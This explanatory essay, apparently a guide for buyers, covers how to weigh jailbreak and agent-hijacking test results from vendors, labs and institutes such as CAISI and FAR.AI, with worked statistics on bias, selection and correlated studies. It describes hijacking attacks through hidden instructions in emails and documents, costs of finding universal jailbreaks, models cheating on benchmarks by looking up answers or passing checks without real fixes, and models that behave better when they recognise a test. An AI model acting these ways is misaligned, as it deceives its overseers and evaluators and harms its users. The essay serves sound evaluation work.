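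DeepSeek had no apparent part in Cisco's test of R1, but Cisco had a commercial interest. It sells AI Defense, which uses a similar testing method, and in its post on R1 it urges companies to buy third-party guardrails. The test included no guardrails, so it doesn't show that they work. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety. The data hardly support this, since the other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest attack success rate of the six. A commercial interest is more likely to affect advice and explanations like these than the count of 50 successful attacks out of 50, which people had checked.

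Anthropic commissioned and published the Trajectory Labs test but had not seen the scenarios, so it could not tune its models to them. That safeguard did not cover the decision to publish, and Anthropic did not say whether Trajectory Labs could have released an unfavorable result on its own. The models also ran at different settings, with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. Anthropic disclosed this difference but gave no results for Sol at other settings.

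A contract can give the developer full control over what outside testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test models before release. Before publishing anything, these testers must submit it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause does not limit refusals to those grounds. OpenAI offers to pay all these testers, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results.

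A researcher who works without a fee and uses an ordinary account avoids such contracts but still has something to gain, because a working attack on a famous product attracts attention that a week of failed attempts does not. Researchers also have reputations to protect, which discourages false alarms. When Willison wrote about Rehberger's attack on auto mode, he vouched for Rehberger as "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". The developer still has some power over these researchers, because those who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes.

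Government institutes do not sell guardrails, but their governments' policies may give them a stake in the results. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States, presents shared evaluation methods as a way to "build trust and support confident adoption" of AI. An institute with that aim may prefer reassuring results. A government competing with another country may welcome results that show weaknesses in that country's models. These possible motives are not evidence that an institute has altered a result.

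### How far an interest weakens a result

Suppose a security firm runs the weak test from the email-agent example, which unsafe models fail 60% of the time and safe models 20%. When a model passes, the firm still reports a failure a quarter of the time, perhaps by counting partial answers. It therefore reports failures for 70% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones, so a reported failure multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 1.75 instead of 3. For the well-known model, a reported failure raises the chance that it is unsafe from 3% to 5.1%, still just above the 4.8% threshold for blocking it. A failure on a neutral test would raise the chance to 8.5%. The firm's result would be completely uninformative only if it reported a failure every time.

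A pass reported by the same firm is as strong evidence as a pass on a neutral test. Unsafe models would get a pass 30% of the time and safe models 60%, so a pass halves the odds that a model is unsafe. Developers' reassuring results, by contrast, count for less, while their admissions of failure keep their full weight. Anthropic's report that auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through is one such admission.

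Nobody knows how often real firms slant their verdicts, so readers can only guess how much to discount them. Readers who have the transcript can check for themselves a claim that a behavior occurred at least once.

### Rules for outside evaluators

The main standard for evaluators' independence is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published in 2025. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, has explained how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for versions of the model without safety filters, discloses its funding, chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information but may not hide unfavorable findings. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The contract clause that OpenAI published in 2025 would let OpenAI block more than confidential business information,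 so SecureBio either has better terms or relies on OpenAI not to use that power.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. None came from the companies themselves, and Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

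*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that donors and former employees tie the forum's members closely to the AI industry. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in AEF-1. AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The hardest problem to fix is that an evaluator may soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model. These ties are a good reason to discount favorable findings somewhat, and disclosures like Transluce's help readers judge by how much.

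In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar evaluators that a leading AI company owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or that accept pay tied to their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company. A firm that sells protection against AI models could satisfy all of this if it disclosed its interest. The rules mainly guard against pressure to be lenient with a developer, whereas a security vendor usually gains by finding problems.

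Access is also very unequal. Most small testers have only the public product, while draft EU rules would give evaluators under the AI Act access to a model's weights, hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's employees can use. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, reviewed the draft rules in April.

### Which results get published

Even honest testers with nothing to sell can produce a misleading public record, because a dull result seldom becomes a blog post. Suppose 20 testers each compare the same two models, using 20 randomly chosen prompts per model, and the true attack success rate is 30% for both. Any one tester has a 5.6% chance of finding a gap of at least six successes, such as 9 against 3. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

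1 − (1 − 0.0563)²⁰ ≈ 69%

That tester reports that one model is three times as easy to jailbreak as the other, and the other 19 testers publish nothing. Every number in the published table is correct, and a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 4%. If all 20 had published, readers could have pooled 400 prompts per model, and the gap between the models would usually have been at most about six percentage points.

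When a developer decides which test results to publish, reassuring results are more likely to be published. An agent that falls for 5% of attacks has a 36% chance of resisting every attack in a test of 20. If its developer commissioned five such tests, each with different attacks, there would be an 89% chance that the agent resisted every attack in at least one of them, giving the developer a perfect score to publish.

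Selection can't fully explain the gap Cisco found between R1 and o1-preview. If the two models had been equally secure, a gap that large would be very unlikely to appear even once in a million tests.

A tester can also be selective within a single study. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) compared R1 with three other models on five tests. The table shows R1's rate of unwanted answers and how many times higher that rate was than each of the other models' rates.

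| Test | R1's rate | Compared with GPT-4o | Compared with o1 | Compared with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 2.5 times | 11 times | 6 times |
| Insecure code, including malware | 78% | 1.25 times | 4.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 4.5 times | 2.5 times | Claude produced almost none |
| Bias | 83% | similar | similar | 3 times |
| "CBRN" | 13% | 2 times | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |

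The report's summary puts R1's rate at 11 times o1's for harmful content, 4 times o1's for insecure code, 4 times GPT-4o's for toxicity and 3 times Claude 3 Opus's for bias. Each comparison uses the rival that gave the largest ratio in that category. Axios repeated the comparison with o1 on insecure code. A company choosing between R1 and GPT-4o would have learned more from the ratio between those two models, 1.25, which implies insecure code rates of 78% for R1 and about 62% for GPT-4o.

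Preregistration, in which testers settle their methods before they start, makes this kind of selection harder. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it best practice, although its guide does not cover jailbreak tests. A consultant could post a dated plan naming the models and comparisons, so that readers would notice if the comparisons changed or the results never appeared.

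### Whether three reports on DeepSeek count as three

Buyers sometimes find several sources that seem to agree only because they all report the same test. Enkrypt AI's test appeared in the full report, in a web summary titled *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025), and in a press release that the Manila Times reprinted as *AI Race Between U.S. and China Takes a Dark Turn* (2025). Axios also covered it.

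Cisco, Enkrypt AI and Palo Alto Networks ran separate tests. Palo Alto Networks' *DeepSeek’s Rise Shows AI Security Remains a Moving Target* (2025) describes three jailbreak techniques, two of which the company's own researchers had discovered. It reports "high rates" of success but gives no figures, and it twice offers readers a free product demonstration. It adequately supports the claim that these jailbreaks can work, but not a success rate or a ranking of models.

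There is no sign that the three firms shared prompts, attacks or judges, but their reports don't contain enough detail to rule it out. Only Cisco named its source of prompts, HarmBench, and only Cisco explained how it judged the answers. Enkrypt AI mentions "synthetic data" without identifying a dataset.

The three firms shared a motive, since they all sell AI security products, and they published within days of one another around the same news event. They also looked for the same kind of weakness. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* notes that earlier public research had mostly tried traditional jailbreaks or political questions. CrowdStrike instead studied flaws in code that DeepSeek wrote, so its result is more clearly separate evidence, but it concerns a different claim.

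Shared flaws greatly reduce what several studies are worth together. Suppose the well-known model in the email-agent example fails three of the weak tests. If the tests err separately, the failures multiply the odds that it is unsafe by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But suppose there is a probability *c* that the tests have so much in common that they always give the same verdict and amount to one test. The failures then multiply the odds by

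(0.6*c* + 0.6³(1 − *c*)) / (0.2*c* + 0.2³(1 − *c*))

| Chance that the three tests amount to one (*c*) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 46% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 22% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 11% |
| 100% | 3 | 8.5% |

Even a 10% chance of a shared flaw cuts the multiplier by about two-thirds. Three independent tests would all wrongly fail a safe model only 0.8% of the time, so even a small chance of a shared flaw makes it the likelier explanation for three false alarms.

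A similar rule applies to averaging attack success rates. If the errors of *m* equally precise studies have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, together they are worth

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

separate studies. With a correlation of 0.5, three studies are worth 1.5, and no number of them can be worth more than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for the DeepSeek reports.

The Enkrypt AI and Cisco reports still agree on which models were easier to jailbreak. Enkrypt AI's ratios imply harmful-content rates of about 4% for o1 and 18% for GPT-4o, compared with 45% for R1. Cisco's rates were much higher, but it put R1, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, in the same order. Two random orderings of three models would match one time in six, so the agreement modestly strengthens the claim that R1 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o, which Cisco's fifty prompts had left uncertain.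 It does not show how often either model would fail.

A buyer would learn more from a test that used different prompts and a different judge, and was run by someone with different interests, than from another vendor's jailbreak test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a related distinction between confirming a developer's claims and adding "robust methodological independence".

### A grey literature checklist applied to Enkrypt AI's report

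Librarians and reviewers often assess grey literature with AACODS, a checklist that Jess Tyndall of Flinders University published in 2010. The name stands for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. The table applies the checklist to Enkrypt AI's report and adds other information that readers of an AI test need.

| AACODS criterion | Enkrypt AI's report | What the reader of an AI test also needs |
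|---|---|---|
| Authority | A known security company, but no named authors | The testers' experience in attacking models |
| Accuracy | A few sentences of method for each test | Number of attempts, the judge and its error rate |
| Coverage | Five kinds of risk, with little about the limits of each test | Harness, settings and attack budget |
| Objectivity | Highlights the largest ratios and recommends services like its own | Whether the tester chose the comparisons in advance |
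| Date | January 2025 | Exact model versions and dates of testing |
| Significance | An early test of an important new model | Whether the evidence is separate from other tests |

The checklist is good at exposing loose reporting. For example, a reader who checks accuracy would notice that all five risks are rated "HIGH", although the rates run from 6.68% to 83%. "CBRN" normally stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but here it covers chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. The web summary rates R1 "Highly Vulnerable" on environmental impact, which none of the five tests measured.

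But a document can do well on all six criteria without giving readers enough information to interpret a percentage. Enkrypt AI's report gives no counts for any of its tests. If its 45% came from 20 attempts, the Wilson interval would be 26% to 66%, and if it came from 1,000, the interval would be 42% to 48%. The toxicity test can't have been tiny, because a result of 6.68% requires a denominator of at least 374. The report also identifies one comparison model only as "gpt-4o", a name that covered several versions.

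Newer lists of what AI evaluators should report fill most of these gaps. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks for the model version and settings, the judge's instructions, confidence intervals and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds the harness, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities and the resources available to the tester. Neither list includes the number of tests the evaluator ran but did not publish, and readers would need that number to correct for selection.

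## How small studies compare with standardized evaluations from labs and institutes

A consultant who supplies everything on the Canadian or OpenAI reporting list still has to design their own test. Staff at an institute or a large laboratory usually start from a written protocol, and they have more money and often better access to the model, so their results are easier to interpret and repeat. Their samples aren't always bigger, though, and a well-chosen small test may match the conditions of a buyer's product more closely.

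### What a written protocol adds

NIST, the US government agency that houses CAISI, released draft guidance on such protocols, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers.

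CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates what a protocol does in practice. The report is dated July 8, 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai had released the model's weights on June 16. CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two public benchmarks to rule out mistakes in its setup. It ran a similar check on DeepSeek V4 in April. A consultant could copy this step with little effort. If a model scores ten points below its published figure on a familiar benchmark, something is probably wrong with the harness, and it is better to know that before running any jailbreaks.

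The protocol also accounted for how each attack was chosen. CAISI had 31 public hijacking attacks and wanted to report the best one against each model, since a real attacker would use whatever works best. But the attack that scores highest in a test usually owes some of its score to luck. Suppose 30 jailbreaks each work on 20% of requests, and a tester tries them all on the same 30 requests. If the successes are independent, the highest measured success rate will average about 36%. CAISI avoided this inflation by picking each attack on one set of scenarios and measuring it on another. In a separate test of cyber misuse, it picked the most effective of 30 jailbreaks for each model, but its description of that test mentions no second set, so those rates may be somewhat too high.

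In the misuse test, CAISI measured both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail each answer contained. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, which a tester who counted only compliance would have missed.

Institutes can also get access that a lone researcher can't. To measure what the strongest American models could do, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' external filters switched off. It then ran its security tests on publicly available models with the filters on. A tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes two years of work by a UK AI Security Institute team with most of the leading laboratories. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work across many harmful requests. It found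 them for every leading system it tried, although better safeguards had made the work much harder.

CAISI reports a margin of error with most of its scores, equal to one standard error, or about half the margin of a 95% interval. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 95.5% ± 1.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% ± 2.0. These ranges don't overlap, but if the scores came from separate samples, equally capable models would still show a gap this large about 10% of the time. On a set of 30 mathematics problems, CAISI gives GPT-5.5's score as 100.0 ± 0.0. The textbook formula gives the same misleading zero margin for DeepSeek R1's 50 out of 50. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 problems is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% on similar problems.

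### New attacks and real products

Standardization is much further along for questions with known answers than for attacks. The NIST draft concentrates on what models can do. The best-practice guide from the international network of government institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes both red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system) and tests of agents. A buyer who wants to know whether an email agent will leak a file needs both red-teaming and agent tests.

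The benchmark body MLCommons has published an early version of a standardized jailbreak test. Testers first grade a system on ordinary harmful requests, then apply publicly known attacks and report the drop in performance, which MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap. Other testers can easily repeat the test, but the gap is misleading on its own. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests normally and 25% under attack, while model B's rates are 40% and 50%. B has the smaller gap, 10 points against 20, but is far less safe, so buyers also need the baseline grade. Because the attacks are public, developers can also prepare for them.

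The results for GLM-5.2 show how much a fixed list of attacks can miss. None of the 31 public attacks hijacked it in tests that combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions (emails, calendar entries and documents). If each of those 12 combinations counts as one piece of evidence, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test was more realistic, but CAISI had to give up breadth to use attacks that adapt, as a small tester does, and covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs.

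CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers change their methods, and that competitions are especially useful for testing models that already resist known attacks. CAISI receives the data from the Gray Swan competition and plans to use it to improve its measurements. A new attack found in a competition can therefore become part of a standardized test, but buyers have to wait for that.

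A good average score may also be weak evidence of how an agent behaves in a particular product. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, cites a study of 14 leading models with more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. Reliability here covers whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with rewording and other small changes, can tell when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures. The researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs and varied prompts as basic requirements, whereas NIST's draft presents the number of runs mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty.

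Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time illustrate their argument for repeated runs. One always fails on the same 30% of tasks, so a company can give those tasks to a person. The other fails on different tasks each time, so the company has to check all its work. A single run gives both agents the same score. The study covers ordinary work and doesn't show that resistance to attack varies as much between runs, but a buyer could use the same design to test that.

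Results can support opposite conclusions even within one institute's report. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits but had no overtly malicious purpose. The first result would reassure a company that runs a public chatbot, but the second is more relevant to one that gives users a coding agent.

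### Cisco's test and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's models provide the best comparison between a small test and a standardized one. CAISI published its evaluation on September 30, 2025, eight months after Cisco's blog post. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. Ticong (2025) adds in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models locally from their published weights rather than through the company's API.

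| | Cisco, January 2025 | CAISI, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 |
| Models for comparison | o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Jailbreak | An automated program | A common jailbreaking technique |
| Success against DeepSeek | 100% (R1) | 94% (R1-0528) |
| Success against the other models | 26% to 96% | 8% |
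| Agent hijacking | Not tested | R1-0528 on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions |

Cisco got the direction right, since both its test and CAISI's found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than the most resistant American ones. The gaps were also similar in size, at 74 percentage points between R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's test and 86 points in CAISI's. CAISI's results would have supported a company that blocked R1 in February 2025 because it was so much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview.

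NIST's summary doesn't give the number of requests or scenarios, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals from it. This hardly matters for the jailbreak result, because even 30 requests per model, the size of CAISI's later cyber misuse set, would be plenty to establish a gap between 94% and 8%. It matters more for the hijacking ratio, because a few extra successful attacks on the American models could change "12 times" considerably.

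The two tests don't show that DeepSeek became more resistant between the 100% and 94% results, because the requests, the attack and the model version all differed. Even if only the version had differed, the drop could be due to chance, since 94% lies within the 93% to 100% interval for Cisco's result. The drop from 26% for o1-preview to 8% for the later American models is equally hard to interpret, because those models may have been safer or CAISI's attack may have been weaker.

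The tests also give different impressions of American models as a group. In Cisco's test, GPT-4o and Llama were nearly as easy to jailbreak as R1, whereas CAISI's single figure of 8% makes the American models look uniformly resistant. That figure depends on which models CAISI included, and Hansen pointed out in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* that xAI's Grok was not among them. Grok models have since done badly in other jailbreak tests, including Cisco's in 2026. CAISI's result is good evidence about the models it tested, but a buyer can't rely on country of origin instead of testing the model itself.

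CAISI's evaluation is more useful than Cisco's for anyone choosing an email agent because it included a hijacking test, and Cisco had nothing comparable. In that test, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials in a simulated environment. Ticong reports that on one task R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. R1 did so about nine times as often, but that ratio doesn't show how high either rate is. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 25 such messages would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The American models were a much better choice, but they still weren't safe enough to handle login codes without other safeguards.

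### What critics said about CAISI's report

*The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, is the most detailed published attack on the evaluation and calls it "a political hit piece disguised as science." Hartford discloses in the essay that he makes uncensored AI models. The institute also has a stake. Its NIST page, titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* after the institute's new name, lists assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards among its duties. These interests don't show whether the measurements were right.

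Hartford mainly objects that the report mixed up the risks of DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, with those of a local copy, which doesn't. The distinction is important because a test of downloaded weights can't show what the app does with its users' data. But Hartford goes too far in concluding that a local copy poses no security threat. If a hidden instruction hijacks an agent with access to email and files, the agent can send a password to an attacker just as easily from a local server.

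Another objection, that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, is wrong as stated because the comparison included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public. CAISI found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights alone don't explain DeepSeek's poor results. Hartford calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but that and CAISI's finding could both be true if the attacks were different. It is fair to object that CAISI included no Llama or Mistral model, because without one it could not say whether DeepSeek or gpt-oss was unusual among open models.

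Hartford also objected that outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks. CAISI's later work on GLM-5.2 gives a good reason to use them anyway. Z.ai said the model's coding ability fell roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On CAISI's private PortBench, the scores were 41.7% and 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker even than the older Opus 4.6. The wider gap on PortBench may mean that GLM-5.2's developers had optimized for public tests, or only that the private tasks were harder. An outside reviewer with access to the private tasks could help determine which explanation is right, and would answer much of Hartford's objection.

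CAISI does not appear to have replied to Hartford directly, but its GLM-5.2 report addresses some of the same points. The report says that CAISI downloaded the weights and that Z.ai's own service may give different results, especially on security. It also includes other open models. Several of its findings favor a Chinese model, such as the clean score against public hijacking attacks. These findings make it less likely that CAISI designed its tests to make every Chinese model look bad, but they don't show that its choice of American models in 2025 was neutral.

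The setup still affects the comparison. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, because a company that hosts GLM-5.2 itself would have no filters unless it added them. This is the right comparison for such a company, but it may understate how well GLM-5.2 would resist attack for a company that uses Z.ai's hosted service or installs its own filters.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

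FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, falls between small studies and the standardized evaluations from labs and institutes. FAR.AI is an independent nonprofit and the leaderboard covers only four models, but the tests used a fixed protocol and several hundred thousand prompts. The leaderboard measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, and its software recombined these into new attacks and tried them on every model.

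According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000. That is more than 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5, a difference far too large to be explained by a few lucky prompts.

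A price is easier to use than a percentage because a buyer can compare it with what an attacker might spend. It also shows how little a cheap failed search proves. Suppose each attempt costs *c* dollars and has the same small chance *u* of finding a working attack, so the expected cost of finding one is *c*/*u*. If *n* attempts all fail, the rule of three says *u* is at most about 3/*n*. The expected cost is then at least

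*cn*/3

or a third of what the tester spent. A consultant who spends $50 and finds nothing can claim only that an attack would cost at least about $17 on average. To support a minimum of $14,000 this way, a tester would need a failed search worth about $42,000. FAR.AI, Anthropic and the institutes can afford that, but most small testers can't.

Under the leaderboard's definition of success, an attack that works on 70% of requests in a domain does not count as universal, so a model could be open to many such attacks and still have a clean record. The leaderboard's prices also assume an attacker who puts in little effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that for some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI calls its results a floor and says it held back some attacks. The test measures whether a model will help with weapons and cyberattacks,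 so it is more relevant to a company offering a public chatbot than to one worried about hidden instructions in its email.

### Faults that standardized tests share

Laboratories run the largest security tests of their own models, but much of the size comes from repetition. For example, in the coding test in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks, an automated attacker made 8,000 attempts across 40 scenarios and broke 13 of them. The Wilson interval for the share of scenarios broken is 20% to 48%, so the share of similar scenarios the attacker could break remains quite uncertain despite the 8,000 attempts.

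The system card has advantages over most small studies. Anthropic could let its attacker adapt over 200 attempts and test the model with and without each safeguard. It also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that labs have more often compared a model only with its own predecessor. That comparison helps a buyer decide whether to upgrade, but not which company to buy from.

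Standardized tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On the three mathematics sets in the GLM-5.2 report, all five models scored between 95% and 100%, so the sets barely distinguished them. If an institute replaces or enlarges such a test, it can no longer compare new scores directly with old ones. CAISI warned that its political censorship scores for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking were not directly comparable with those from the DeepSeek evaluation, because it had since added questions. Small changes in procedure also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a special prompt from Z.ai.

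Some models have also passed tests by cheating. In late 2025 CAISI published an audit of its own transcripts, which it searched with an AI tool before people confirmed each case of successful cheating. Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges in which an agent must find a secret string. GPT-5 found the answer on the internet three times and o3 once. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit known software flaws, several models produced the required effect without using the intended flaw. Some of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found. On the 498 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up how someone else had fixed the problem, and o4-mini passed the automated checks on five tasks without properly fixing the software.

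The effect of false passes on a score depends on the size of the benchmark. Five false passes out of 498 raise a score by one percentage point, while one out of 15 raises it by almost seven. On Cybench, cheating could have added at most 7.5 points to GPT-5's score. Ticong reports scores of 74% for GPT-5 and 40% for DeepSeek V3.1 in the September evaluation, so cheating on that scale would not explain the gap. But it could easily reverse the order of two models with closer scores. On Cybench, only two of the more capable models succeeded at cheating.

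These counts are minimums, because the tool may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in CAISI's search tried to guess at least one Cybench answer, though none guessed correctly. CAISI found the problem only by reading what the agents had done, which a small tester with 40 transcripts can do without special software. The Princeton researchers make a similar case for publishing transcripts. In their own work, transcripts revealed incorrect charges and refunds that did not show up in the final scores.

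A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes a share *r* of the scenarios and resists every attack in those, but attacks succeed at rate *p* in the rest and in real use. The measured success rate is then (1 − *r*)*p*. Model A, with a real rate of 10%, would score 2% if it recognized 80% of the scenarios. Model B, with a real rate of 5%, would score 4% if it recognized 20%. The test would wrongly rank Model A as more secure, and adding more scenarios of the same kind would make that ranking look more certain.

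Small and standardized tests are both open to this error, but not always equally. CAISI's hijacking test uses artificial emails, calendars and documents, which a model might learn to recognize. A company can build scenarios from copies of its own messages, with private details removed, and run them in the harness it actually uses. A model should find those scenarios harder to distinguish from real work, although it could still recognize a test from an obviously planted instruction.

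### How buyers can use both kinds

A standardized evaluation is better than a small test for drawing up a shortlist, provided its setup resembles the company's. The relevant results are those on downloaded weights if the company will host the model itself, and those with the provider's filters on if it will use a hosted service. A small test can then cover what the evaluation left out, including the company's own harness and documents, and attacks published since.

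The small test should include some public items from the standardized evaluation, run in a setup as close to the original as possible. If the results differ greatly from the published ones, the company should suspect its harness, its judge or a change in the model. Without these items, the company could mistake a fault in its own test for a weakness in the product.

The company can also combine the two rates. Suppose a standardized test finds that attacks hijack a model 8% of the time, and ten of the company's own 50 attacks succeed, or 20%. Let *σ* be the standard error of the company's result, here 5.7 points, and let *τ* be how far the true rate in a particular product typically lies from the standardized rate. If the standardized test is precise for its own conditions, a reasonable weight for the company's result is

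*w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²)

and the standardized rate gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*.

| Typical difference between product and standardized test (*τ*) | Weight on the company's own test | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 22% | 10.6% |
| 10 points | 76% | 17% |
| 20 points | 93% | 19% |

The company has to guess *τ*, but guessing requires it to consider how closely the two setups match. *τ* might be small for a plain chatbot with the provider's usual settings. It is probably large for an agent with unusual tools and access to private files, and then even 50 prompts deserve more weight than a much bigger test of a different setup. If one of the ten successful attacks leaked a customer file, the company should fix the flaw that allowed it, whatever the combined rate is.

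Governments have begun to make testing part of purchasing. CAISI has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. NIST says the agreement will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a government platform for AI tools. If the results reach the officials who choose the models, those officials will have more evidence than the state and local agencies whose vendors often reported no performance results. Each agency will still need to test the finished product, because the same model can be safe in a tool that summarizes public documents and unsafe in one that can send payments.

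NIST announced a voluntary program on July 27, 2026 that will also test models on data their developers have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will start with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so it does not yet help anyone choosing a model for its security. NIST cautions that early results will be based on only a few datasets and that publishing a result does not mean it endorses the product.

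The program also lets researchers and other experts contribute original datasets. In return, NIST runs leading models on them and shares the comparison with the contributors. If NIST extends this to security, a small firm with 40 good attack scenarios could have models tested on them under the same conditions without publishing the scenarios. The firm would still need more scenarios to distinguish between models that perform similarly.
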